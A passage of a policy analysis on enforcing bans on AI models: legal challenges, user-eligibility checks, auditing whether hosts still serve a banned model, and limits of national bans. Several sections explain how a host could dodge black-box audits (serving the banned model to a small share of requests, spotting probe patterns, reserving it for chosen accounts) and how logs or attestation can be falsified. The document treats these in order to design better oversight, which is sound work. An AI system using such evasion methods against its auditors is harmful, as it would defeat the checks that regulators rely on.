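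Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The press had reported no decision by 4 December.

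For now, contractors should treat the FASCSA order as binding, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

### DeepSeek on government devices and prohibited uses in the EU

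Governments have also banned their own staff from using DeepSeek. Texas Governor Greg Abbott prohibited it on state-issued devices on 31 January 2025. A few days later, Australia's Department of Home Affairs told federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from all government systems and devices, and to prevent staff from installing or using them.

A ban on employees using a model is fairly easy to check on work devices, because the employer owns them. Its technicians can remove the banned app from every work phone at once, block the website and look for attempts to reach it. They can't do this on an employee's own phone. They also can't tell from a list of installed apps whether another company's product uses a DeepSeek model. The 2026 ban for US civilian agencies covers such products, so it has to rely largely on what suppliers disclose.

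The EU AI Act puts a duty on private users as well. Because Article 5 covers use as well as sale, an employer that buys a tool for inferring its workers' emotions can break the law along with the seller. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. For a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion, the limit is

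€2 billion × 0.07 = €140 million.

The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and each member state decides whether to fine its own public bodies. National authorities are unlikely to discover a banned AI tool in an office by themselves, so they will probably depend on complaints from workers, who may not know that the tool exists.

### What a provider can learn about a user

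A provider that has to turn people away needs some fact about each user. The usual checks establish different facts:

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Location, from the internet address | Where the connection appears to come from | Who the user is, and whether she is really there |
| Payment | The country of the bank and the name on the account | Who types the prompts |
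| Company ownership | Who controls the customer | The nationality and location of its staff |
| Identity document | That a named person exists and has shown the document | Her nationality, if it is a driving licence, and whether she is the one using the account later |
| Nationality | Her citizenship | Where she is, whom she works for and whether she has a green card |

Suppose a Chinese citizen with a US green card works for an Ohio company owned by a Canadian pension fund. She is visiting Berlin and connects through her employer's US network. The June order required a licence to provide Fable to any foreign person or anywhere abroad. As a permanent resident, she isn't a foreign person under the export regulations, but Anthropic would still have needed a licence because she is in Germany.

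Checks on her internet address, which points to Ohio, and the company's American card would wrongly allow her access. A passport check would block her, but for the wrong reason. When she flies home, Anthropic can serve her without a licence, so the first two checks give the right answer and the passport check gives the wrong one. The company's Canadian ownership is irrelevant in both cases, though it would be the first thing to check under a ban on foreign-controlled companies.

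A provider could combine the checks, but it would have to decide what to do when their results conflict. If it refuses anyone who fails a single check, it will turn away many people the ban doesn't cover, but if it accepts anyone who passes one, the ban will be easy to get around.

Most checks happen only when a customer signs up. In 2025, OpenAI began asking developers to verify their organisation with a government identity document before using some of its advanced models. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. The check lets OpenAI hold a person responsible, but OpenAI can't use it to identify which of that person's colleagues sent a request.

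Employers know more about their staff, but they can face legal claims over how they check citizenship. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle US Justice Department claims over its export-compliance checks. The department found that the company had unnecessarily required permanent residents to show foreign passports as a condition of employment. An employer that hurried to sort its staff by passport after the June order could have made a similar mistake.

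### Anthropic's ownership rule and the fraudulent accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but it found that Chinese companies could reach the model through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, it changed its terms to exclude companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. The rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

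The word "indirectly" leaves room for argument. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Germany. Multiplying the shares gives

0.6 × 0.6 = 36%,

which is below the limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, and the holding company controls the German firm. Anthropic's reference to control suggests that it would exclude the firm. To do so, it has to know about both links, and many countries don't publish who owns private companies.

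In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. It said that in one case a network of intermediaries ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

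All these numbers are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check them without its account records. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the problem, since it used the report to argue for export controls on chips. If the numbers are right, the average account had

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 667 exchanges.

A programmer could easily have that many in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would have stopped few of them unless it also restricted ordinary customers. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and information from other companies. It had to compare accounts, which it could do only after they had been used for a while.

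The report shows that a determined organisation can get past checks at sign-up, but not how often the checks work, because Anthropic didn't say how many fraudulent accounts it had refused. The type of user it describes is also unusually easy to notice after sign-up, because thousands of accounts asking similar questions form a pattern. One foreign engineer fixing his own code looks like any other engineer, so monitoring for suspicious behaviour would help enforce a ban on distillation much more than a ban based on nationality.

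### Customers the developer can't see

All these checks apply only to the developer's own customers. When an integrator such as GitHub sends requests under its own credential, the developer can check GitHub's address, bank and owners, but learns nothing from them about the programmer who wrote the prompt.

Integrators could pass on more information about their users. Anthropic's API has an optional field where integrators can enter a code for each user, and Anthropic tells them not to put names or email addresses in it. With this code, Anthropic can ask an integrator to block a single abusive user. The code doesn't reveal who the user is. Adding the user's nationality would mean sending sensitive personal data with every request to a company the user has no contract with.

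The integrator could instead do the check itself and tell the developer only that the user passed. This is better for privacy, but the developer has to trust the integrator, which loses revenue whenever it turns somebody away. The integrator may also lack the information to do the check if its customer is an employer that assigns accounts to staff.

Automated use makes the question even harder. Greenberg Traurig warned after the June order that foreign staff might be using the models indirectly, through internal tools or autonomous agents that pass requests on. For example, an American manager might set up an agent to review new code, and a colleague in Toronto might read the reviews. A login check would see only the American's account and miss the foreign person abroad, so the company would have to trace who receives the results.

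### Lists of approved users

A provider can avoid some of these problems by listing the users it will serve and refusing everyone else. Lutnick's annex of 26 June took this approach by listing the US institutions that could use Mythos 5.

Developers run similar schemes of their own. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, companies apply for whole teams, and OpenAI's models then refuse fewer of their security requests. Project Glasswing began that April with a few dozen security vendors and technology companies, along with the US government, according to HSF Kramer.

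Lists of approved users suit a model that is useful to a limited group and dangerous in the wrong hands. They let the provider review who an applicant is and what it plans to do, instead of relying on a hurried check at login. But a stolen password for a listed organisation is more valuable to an attacker than one for an ordinary account, and the provider may not notice that somebody else is using it. The government and the developer may also disagree about who belongs on the list, as they did over a South Korean telecommunications firm in Project Glasswing.

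Reviews take time. If 100,000 organisations apply and 20 reviewers each clear 10 a day, the last applicant waits

100,000 ÷ (20 × 10) = 500 working days,

or about two years. These reviews would also be fairly quick ones. The Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before it allowed the company to support classified projects.

Checking individuals also means collecting more information about them. After the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer reported. Stored identity documents are an obvious target for thieves. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. A provider can reduce this risk by recording that a user passed the check and deleting the document, though it may then have trouble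 proving to an investigator that it checked properly.

Exclusion mostly harms people without a large institution behind them. A bank can assign a lawyer to fill in the application, and officials have probably heard of the bank. A volunteer in Brazil who maintains software the bank depends on may have no employer to vouch for her and no American identity document. She might use Mythos to find a flaw before an attacker does, but she would be among the last people to get onto a list of US institutions.

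## Testing whether a host has stopped serving a model

After Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, anyone with an API key could send the model a request and get an error back. That was good evidence that Anthropic had closed the route its customers normally used. But an error doesn't show whether a host is still running the model in some other way. A host could keep serving the same weights under another model's name, or through a private address open to a few customers.

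An auditor has to find out whether the host is still running the model and, if the ban is only partial, who is using it. Outsiders can look for a hidden model by sending prompts and studying the answers. To learn who else is using the model, they need records, which the host usually holds.

### Recognising a model by its answers

Asking a model for its name is of little use. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three open-weight models a hidden instruction to say they were Meta's Llama, and the models generally did so.

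A statistical comparison is harder to fool. The auditor collects the banned model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, then sends the same prompts to the suspect service and measures whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. The auditor needs many answers from each because models generate text partly at random and rarely produce the same long answer twice.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a formal test. They took 25 snippets of Wikipedia articles in five languages, asked a model to continue each one, and kept up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each continuation. With an average of ten continuations per snippet, each side of the comparison had 250 answers. To compare two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. They then combined the averages into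 a distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the suspect set − 2 × similarity between the two sets.

Suppose two answers from the banned model agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the suspect service also agree at 12, and one answer from each agrees at only 8. Leaving out a rescaling step in the published test, the distance is

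12 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 8.

If the same model had written all the answers, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To see how far from zero the distance could be by chance, the auditor can randomly split all the answers into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this a thousand times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the distances from the random splits, the auditor concludes that the two original sets came from different sources.

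In simulations with altered versions of known models, such as compressed or watermarked ones, the test typically detected the alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It did better when one model replaced another, detecting every swap except some within Meta's Llama family. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

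### Adapting the tests to a ban

Researchers developed these tests to protect customers from model substitution, in which a host charges for one model and serves a cheaper one. A host that breaks a ban instead claims to serve a permitted model and secretly serves the banned one. A customer has good grounds to complain if the answers don't match the model she paid for, but an auditor has to show that a service's answers do match the banned model's. Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

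It is safer to compare the service with several known models and see which one its answers match best. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* by asking models to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option. If the banned model picks blue 60% of the time and the permitted one 30%, an auditor who asks 50 times should get about 30 blues from the first and 15 from the second. A service that picks blue 31 times is much more likely to be running the banned model.

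In their audit, they ask five such questions 50 times each. They tested it on 16 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, substituting each model for each of the others. For the four models they studied at different sample sizes, the audit reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. They estimated that one audit of these models would cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

These tests need answers from the banned model, which become hard to get once a ban works. Miao and colleagues collect 5,000 reference answers from each model and store them for later audits, at a cost of less than a dollar for each of the four models they priced. A regulator could do the same before ordering a shutdown. If it didn't, it would have to ask the developer to run the model again, and so rely on a company it might also be auditing. The testing exemption in the draft clause above would at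 least make it legal to run the model for this purpose.

One set of reference answers may also not be enough, because the same weights can behave differently on different hosts. A host might compress the weights, add hidden instructions, or change the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model and found detectable differences in 14 of them. A host that ran Fable's weights with a new hidden instruction might therefore fail to match the answers a regulator collected from Anthropic. The regulator should collect reference answers under several settings and treat a poor match as weak evidence of compliance.

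### Hosts that serve the banned model only sometimes

A host can make detection much harder by using the banned model for only a fraction of requests. In the example with the colours, suppose it sends 10% of requests to the banned model and the rest to the permitted one. It will then choose blue

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 33%

of the time, or 16.5 times in 50 on average instead of 15. The auditor couldn't notice this, because the number of blues would vary by about three from one audit to the next anyway.

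Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in the MMD test. When they mixed answers from a compressed version of a model with answers from the original, the test did no better than chance once the compressed version supplied only 20% of them. (A compressed copy is an especially hard case, since it behaves much like the original.)

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) made good progress on this problem in *API-TAIL* by examining answers one at a time. On their own computer, they run the model the host claims to be using and measure how unlikely that model would be to produce each word of the host's answers. A higher temperature or a hidden instruction tends to make all the answers less likely, so they adjust for that first. An answer from another model tends to stand out even after the adjustment. The auditor counts these odd answers and raises an alert if there are more than an honest host would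 produce. In one of their set-ups, honest settings produced up to seven odd answers in 200, so an eighth raised the alert.

With 200 requests, the method detected a 10% share of another model at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Two older methods, including the MMD test, detected none when Mei and colleagues adjusted them to allow for the same variety of honest settings. But in longer answers, the new method almost never detected one version of the claimed model's predecessor, even when that version supplied a quarter of them.

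This approach suits a ban because the regulator needs the weights of the permitted model, not the banned one. If a host claims to serve Kimi K2.7 Code, the regulator can download that model and check whether all the answers plausibly came from it. If the host claims to serve Claude Opus 4.8, the regulator needs Anthropic's help. The method shows only that some answers came from something other than the claimed model, so the regulator would still have to identify what produced them.

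### False alarms and rare requests

A regulator looking for a few offenders among many services will mostly find innocent ones, even with a good test. Suppose 20 of 10,000 services still run a banned model, and a test catches 95% of offenders but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The regulator can expect

20 × 0.95 = 19 true alerts and 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones.

Only about one alert in six is correct, so an alert should lead to a closer look, not a penalty. At the 5% false-alarm rate researchers often use, about 500 alerts would be false.

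A second test should use a different method from the first. If the two tests' errors were independent, only 18 offenders and one innocent service would still be flagged. Running the same test again often repeats the mistake and makes the regulator more confident in a wrong answer. In the study by Mei and colleagues, one honest provider openly added its own instructions to every request, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

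Published false-alarm rates also rest on few honest services. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by what they can recall at the edge of their knowledge, reports that its method caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests. But a test with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would raise no false alarms in 16 independent controls about 5% of the time. A regulator that wanted similar confidence that the rate was below 1% would need about 300 controls without a false alarm.

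Advertisements are poor evidence too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't sell them. Of 24 models checked at three of these resellers, 11 failed an identity test. A website that advertised Fable during a ban might therefore be deceiving its customers with a different model, which wouldn't break the ban.

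Rare use creates the opposite difficulty. Suppose a host gives the banned model 0.1% of its requests, chosen at random, and an auditor sends 3,000 probes. The probability that none of them reaches the banned model is

(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

If a host diverts 0.1% of its traffic to the banned model, 3,000 probes have about a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, but the auditor also has to recognise its answers. On average, only three of the 3,000 answers will come from the banned model. If 1% of the permitted model's answers look equally odd, there will be about 30 of those, give or take five, and three more won't stand out. Zhang, Zhang and Qin calculate that the number of requests an audit needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of traffic that the host diverts. For pairs of models that it could separate well enough, their method had an average power of 85% when that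 share was 30%, which is 300 times the share assumed here.

The calculation also assumes that the host can't tell a probe from a customer's request. Few customers ask a model to choose a colour 50 times in a row, and a host that spotted this pattern could send those requests to the permitted model. Probes drawn from real conversations, like those in *API-TAIL*, are harder to spot. But if the host reserves the banned model for ten chosen accounts, an auditor with a new account won't reach it however many probes she sends.

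Black-box tests work best for catching a host that serves the banned model to ordinary customers under another name. They are cheap enough to run on thousands of services every week. To catch a host that hides the model carefully, an auditor needs evidence from inside the host's operations.

### Logs, inspections, attestation and proofs

| Evidence | What it can show | Main cost | Whom the auditor has to trust |
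|---|---|---|---|
| Host's logs | Which model the host recorded for each request | Storage and staff time | The host |
| Re-running logged requests | Whether the named model plausibly wrote the logged answers | Computing power and access to the weights | The host, to have logged every request |
| On-site inspection | What the machines hold and run during the visit | Skilled inspectors and some disruption | The host, to have disclosed every site |
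| Network taps | What passes through the monitored connections | Equipment on every connection | The makers and installers of the taps |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a particular machine loaded, and which model if the signature covers the weights | Usually a few per cent of speed | The chip maker, and often the cloud company |
| Cryptographic proof | That particular weights produced a particular answer | From under 1% extra time to several minutes per answer | Whoever identified those weights as a permitted model |

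Logs are the easiest evidence to obtain, but also the easiest to falsify. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way for an auditor to check individual entries by rerunning them. For each logged request, the host states which model, settings and random seed it used (the seed is a number that fixes the model's random choices). The auditor runs the same model on the same text and checks whether the results differ from the log by more than ordinary rounding errors would cause. This could expose a host that logged Fable's answers as Opus 4.8's, but it can't detect requests that the host left out of the log.

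An inspector at the data centre can search for the banned weights by their hash, but finding them may not prove a violation, because a shutdown order could require the company to preserve them. She has to find out whether any machine is running them. If the host knows she is coming, it can stop the model before she arrives and restart it afterwards, so surprise visits are much more useful than scheduled ones.

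Network taps can monitor a site between inspectors' visits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. It would have to cover every external connection, since a host could serve the banned model over an unmonitored one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests putting tamper-evident taps on individual servers or chips and recording random samples, which an inspector could compare with what the host had declared. The main problem it raises is that the inspector can't read encrypted traffic if the host won't supply the keys.

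Hardware attestation lets an auditor check some of a host's claims against signed reports from its machines. When a protected machine starts, it measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key traceable to the manufacturer. A remote auditor can then compare that measurement with the one expected for approved software. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the central processor and the graphics chip each supply a signed report, and the graphics chip releases its encryption keys only after both have passed. To verify a ban, the signed measurement must also cover the model's weights, because otherwise the host could load any model, including a banned one, into approved software.

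Protecting a machine slows it modestly. Cai and colleagues measured a 15% fall in output when a protected machine handled one request at a time, but less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to normal commercial use. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports a slowdown below 7% for most requests on Nvidia's Hopper chips and near zero for larger models.

Trust is a bigger problem than speed. Cai and colleagues point out that attestation moves the customer's trust from the host to the hardware manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the main commercial products as essentially collaborations between chip makers and cloud operators. An auditor may therefore still depend partly on the company she is auditing. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from protected machines.

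According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Amazon Bedrock nor Google's Vertex AI let customers verify inference this way through their APIs, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a service. The paper estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it, because the hardware already exists. A legal requirement would probably be necessary, since a host that is secretly still serving a banned model won't volunteer to be checked.

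Cryptographic proofs don't depend on a chip maker's honesty. The developer or host publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then sends a proof that those weights produced the answer. A regulator could publish a list of commitments for permitted models, and anyone could check that an answer came from one of them. *NanoZK* (2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which hides the weights from the auditor and can hide the prompt too, although the host still sees it.

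The strongest proofs are still far too slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one answer from Llama-2-7B, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. At that speed, a host with a million requests a day would need

388.3 × 1,000,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 4,500 machines

working around the clock on nothing but proofs. Its own protocol takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the record of a calculation, but relies on a weaker assumption, that different models leave distinguishable traces inside the calculation. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, report another scheme that adds less than 1% to the time that a Llama 2 model takes. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims its proofs at commercial APIs and ties them to weights that the developer fixes at publication. None of these results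 shows that a cloud company could run such proofs for a frontier model at full scale, but the cost is falling quickly.

Attestation and proofs are most useful to honest customers. An insurer, for example, could require them from its host and keep them to show an investigator that a permitted model had handled its insurance claims. A customer who wants the banned model won't ask for a proof, and the host won't offer one.

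### Proving that no machine runs the model

Because an attestation covers only one machine and a proof covers only one answer, a host would have to account for all its machines to show that it has stopped running a banned model altogether. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how this might work. Each chip would issue a signed receipt for its work, and an auditor would compare the total work on the receipts with the chips' combined capacity. If the receipts accounted for all the capacity and none involved the banned model, the host couldn't have run it.

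In practice, the receipts won't account for all of the chips' computing capacity, because chips sit idle, break down and repeat work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that a developer declares as 10^25 operations but that takes 1.5 × 10^25, because the chips repeat some calculations to save memory.

Even a small amount of unexplained chip capacity could hide a violation of a use ban. Suppose a host has 10,000 chips and can account for 98% of their capacity, which leaves the equivalent of 200 chips unexplained. If the banned model handles 0.1% of requests and needs about as much computing per request as the other models, it occupies only 10 chips, a twentieth of the unexplained capacity. A regulator could therefore use this method to rule out a large hidden service, but not a small one. The method works much better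 for large training runs, its main purpose.

### Finding out who used the model

Under a total ban, any use outside the exemptions is a breach. Under a partial ban, such as the one that let listed organisations use Mythos 5 after 26 June, the auditor has to know who sent each request. The auditor can't tell this from the model's answers, because Mythos writes the same kind of answer for a listed bank as for somebody who has stolen the bank's password.

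An investigator would naturally start with the host's usage logs, which are often incomplete. AWS keeps the text of Fable requests for at most 30 days, so an investigator who arrives six weeks late may find only billing records. Logs also identify only the host's direct customer, who may be hard to trace. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues surveyed 17 unofficial resellers and found that 15 were run by individuals who didn't clearly disclose their identities.

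Logs also contain private information. Prompts to a coding assistant may include a company's unreleased software, and prompts to a chatbot may include somebody's medical history. A regulator that read them all to enforce a ban on one model would be running a large surveillance programme. It could instead ask for only the time, account, model and length of each request, which is enough to compare the accounts with a list of approved organisations. But without the text, the auditor can't re-run the requests to check that the host has named the right model, so she would need the full text for at least a small random sample.

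Stronger privacy protection makes it harder to check how people use a model. A machine with hardware protection can hide prompts and answers even from the cloud company that owns it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which uses attestation, also doesn't keep a user's data after answering. Such a system could give an auditor excellent evidence of which software was running but almost none of what people did with it.

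Finally, the party under audit holds the log and can change it. A host could send the regulator a hash of each day's log, so that the regulator could detect any later change. The hash wouldn't reveal requests that the host never logged, but an auditor could look for those by comparing the host's records with another company's. If GitHub recorded 10,000 requests to a model on a day when its host recorded 9,400, one of the two companies would have to explain the difference of 600. The comparison works only if the companies aren't hiding the same requests.

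The regulator can also test the controls directly by trying to get access that it shouldn't have. Suppose it opens 300 accounts that the ban should exclude, and the host turns them all away. If the host wrongly admitted 1% of such accounts, the chance of this result would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05,

so the true rate is probably lower. This is a useful check because it doesn't rely on the host's records. It does rely on the regulator's accounts resembling those of real evaders, who may be better at forging documents than civil servants are.

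### The audit clause in the AI Kill Switch bill

The US House of Representatives' AI Kill Switch bill covers verification in one sentence. After a company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order, the Secretary of Homeland Security "shall through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review verify compliance". (Telemetry is operational data that a system records about itself.) As Anadolu explains, the bill doesn't give the department direct access to developers' servers, so officials would have to check afterwards.

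The clause has two strengths. The word "shall" requires the Secretary to verify compliance rather than simply accept the company's confirmation. The list of methods is broad enough to include nearly everything described above, from test prompts to attestation.

The main weakness of the audit duty is that it begins only when the company confirms that it has obeyed the order. The bill requires confirmation "as soon as practicable" but sets no deadline, so a company that was slow to obey, or didn't intend to, could delay the audit by saying nothing. The Secretary could still investigate, issue subpoenas and seek penalties for the missing confirmation, but it makes little sense to guarantee an audit only when a company claims to have obeyed. The sponsors could fix this by starting the duty a fixed time after the order, perhaps 24 hours, whether or not the company has confirmed.

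The clause also seems to require only one check by the Secretary. A host could pass that inspection on Monday and restart the model on Tuesday. A ban that lasts for weeks needs repeated checks at unpredictable times until the Secretary lifts the ban.

There may also be no evidence to check. A company under an order must preserve its telemetry, but the bill doesn't define the term or require companies to record anything beforehand. If a host doesn't log which model answered each request, it has no such record to preserve. The Secretary's rules on shutdown capability would be a good place to require a basic record of each request's time, account and model, with a hash of the weights. The sponsors could also require the developer to supply reference answers before it shuts the model down.

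The audit duty covers only the company that received the order. If the Secretary orders Anthropic to stop Fable, the clause doesn't require anyone to verify that AWS has stopped its copy. The bill doesn't limit the subpoena power to covered companies, so the Secretary could use it to obtain records from AWS or GitHub, but this would not include an inspection of AWS's machines.

The legal effect of an audit finding is also uncertain. The bill excuses a violation that is minor or results from a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. If an auditor found that a routing error had sent 0.1% of a host's requests to the banned model, the host could fix the error and argue that no violation had occurred. This is fair for an honest mistake, but deliberately routing the same share of requests would look much the same from outside. The 30 days also run from discovery,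 so the period never begins for a host that never checks its own routing. An emergency order should allow much less time for correction and require the host to show that the error was accidental.

Outsiders would learn little about this process. The bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, which is reasonable for weights and customer records. But the Secretary's report to Congress has to describe only the incident, the finding behind the order, the actions ordered and the company involved. It doesn't have to include the audit's result, so Congress could learn that the Secretary had ordered a model taken offline without finding out whether the order was followed.

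## Open weights, foreign hosts and substitute models

An audit under the AI Kill Switch bill could show, at best, that an American company had stopped serving a banned model. It would not detect people with their own copy, hosts in other countries, or users who had moved to a different model that does the same things. A national ban's effect depends on how many people can use one of these alternatives and how soon.

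### Copies that nobody can recall

Suppose the US government banned Kimi K2.7 Code, the open-weight model that GitHub offers in Copilot. GitHub and other American hosts could stop serving it within hours, and an order to a repository such as Hugging Face could end downloads from there. (Neither US bill clearly provides for such an order, because a repository only stores a model's files, without training or running the model.)

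Copies that people had already downloaded would keep working. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills a terabyte. On a connection of one gigabit a second, the download takes

(10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^9 = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. The file fits on a portable drive, so its owner can pass it on without using the internet at all.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that the developer's loss of control is permanent. This permanence benefits honest users, because no provider can change or discontinue a model they have built a product on.

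A legislature could go further and make it illegal to run the weights, or even to keep them. Most companies would obey, since an employee or auditor might report them. A criminal with his own server would be unlikely to be caught unless the police searched it for some other reason. If both attackers and defenders use a model, such a ban could easily do more harm than good, because defenders are more likely to comply.

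The best time to stop an open-weight model is therefore before its developer publishes the weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. If it had found the opposite, the two governments would have had at most 11 days to act before the planned release, and neither could give orders to a developer in China.

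The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly didn't cover open ones in August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Open models seem to need that review more, because a developer can still withdraw a closed model if reviewers miss a danger, while the review before release may be the only chance to stop a dangerous open one.

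Theft creates a similar problem for closed models. Someone who stole only Fable's weights would have the equivalent of Mythos, because Fable's classifiers would not come with them. An order to Anthropic would not affect the stolen copy. The thief would still need powerful hardware, and a company renting it out could cut off access if it noticed what was running.

### What Italy and Germany did about DeepSeek

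The European measures against DeepSeek's chatbot concerned personal data and left the company's models available, though they are sometimes called bans on DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to two DeepSeek companies on 28 January 2025. According to datenschutz-notizen, it asked about the chatbot's website and app, including what personal data the companies collected, why, and on what legal basis.

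The companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante found this reply wholly insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, according to its press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order itself, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), names only the two companies. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* gives the legal basis as Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns* reports that the Garante also asked the Italian government to block the app. The Garante presumably doubted that companies which denied its authority would obey it.

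Germany took a slower route. On 6 May 2025, the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The two companies then had to review the notice and decide whether to block the apps.

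This method gets around DeepSeek's refusal to cooperate by using companies that, unlike DeepSeek, have offices in the EU. But it leaves app stores to decide a hard legal question. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that Apple and Google would become something like judges of complicated data-protection disputes, and that non-binding notices could make an app illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another.

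Even full compliance would have left most routes to the models open:

| Route to a DeepSeek model | Italian order | German notices |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | Covered | New downloads only, if the stores agreed |
| DeepSeek's website | Covered | Not covered |
| Another company's service running the model | Not covered | Not covered |
| A private copy of the weights | Not covered | Not covered |

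The remaining routes were easy to use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through both DeepSeek's own service and Fireworks, an outside host. An Italian company could also have used Fireworks, or downloaded the weights and kept its data in Milan.

This was arguably a good result for the regulators. They objected to how DeepSeek handled personal data, and a user who runs the model on her own machine doesn't send DeepSeek any. The same measures would have been nearly useless against a model that helped people write attack code, because that help doesn't depend on who runs the model.

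### Stopping a host in another country

A government that wants to stop a foreign host can try to block its own residents' access to the host, pressure the host, or ask the host's government to act.

| Measure | Who has to act | What it can stop | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network blocking | Internet providers at home | Direct connections to known addresses | A virtual private network (VPN), or a new address |
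| App-store removal | Apple and Google | New installations on phones, and updates | The host's website or API |
| Sanctions | Banks, suppliers and customers | Payments, equipment and business contracts | A host that needs none of these from the country imposing sanctions |
| Agreement between states | The host's own government | The service itself | Moving to a country outside the agreement |

Network blocking works best on people who don't much care which model they use. A VPN sends a user's traffic through a computer in another country, so her internet provider can't see which site she is visiting. An integrator abroad can also bypass the block, without anyone intending it, if its product sends requests to the banned host. Blocking can also cut off unrelated websites, because they often share an address with the one the government wants to block.

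Removing an app affects many ordinary users but few programmers, who normally use a model through its API. Removal is therefore a reasonable way to restrict a consumer chatbot but a poor way to stop attackers who write their own software.

Sanctions are probably the strongest measure that one country can take alone. A commercial host needs payments and chips, and many foreign banks will drop a sanctioned customer to keep their access to the US financial system. But sanctions take time to work and have little effect on a host funded by its own government or on volunteers who run a model for free.

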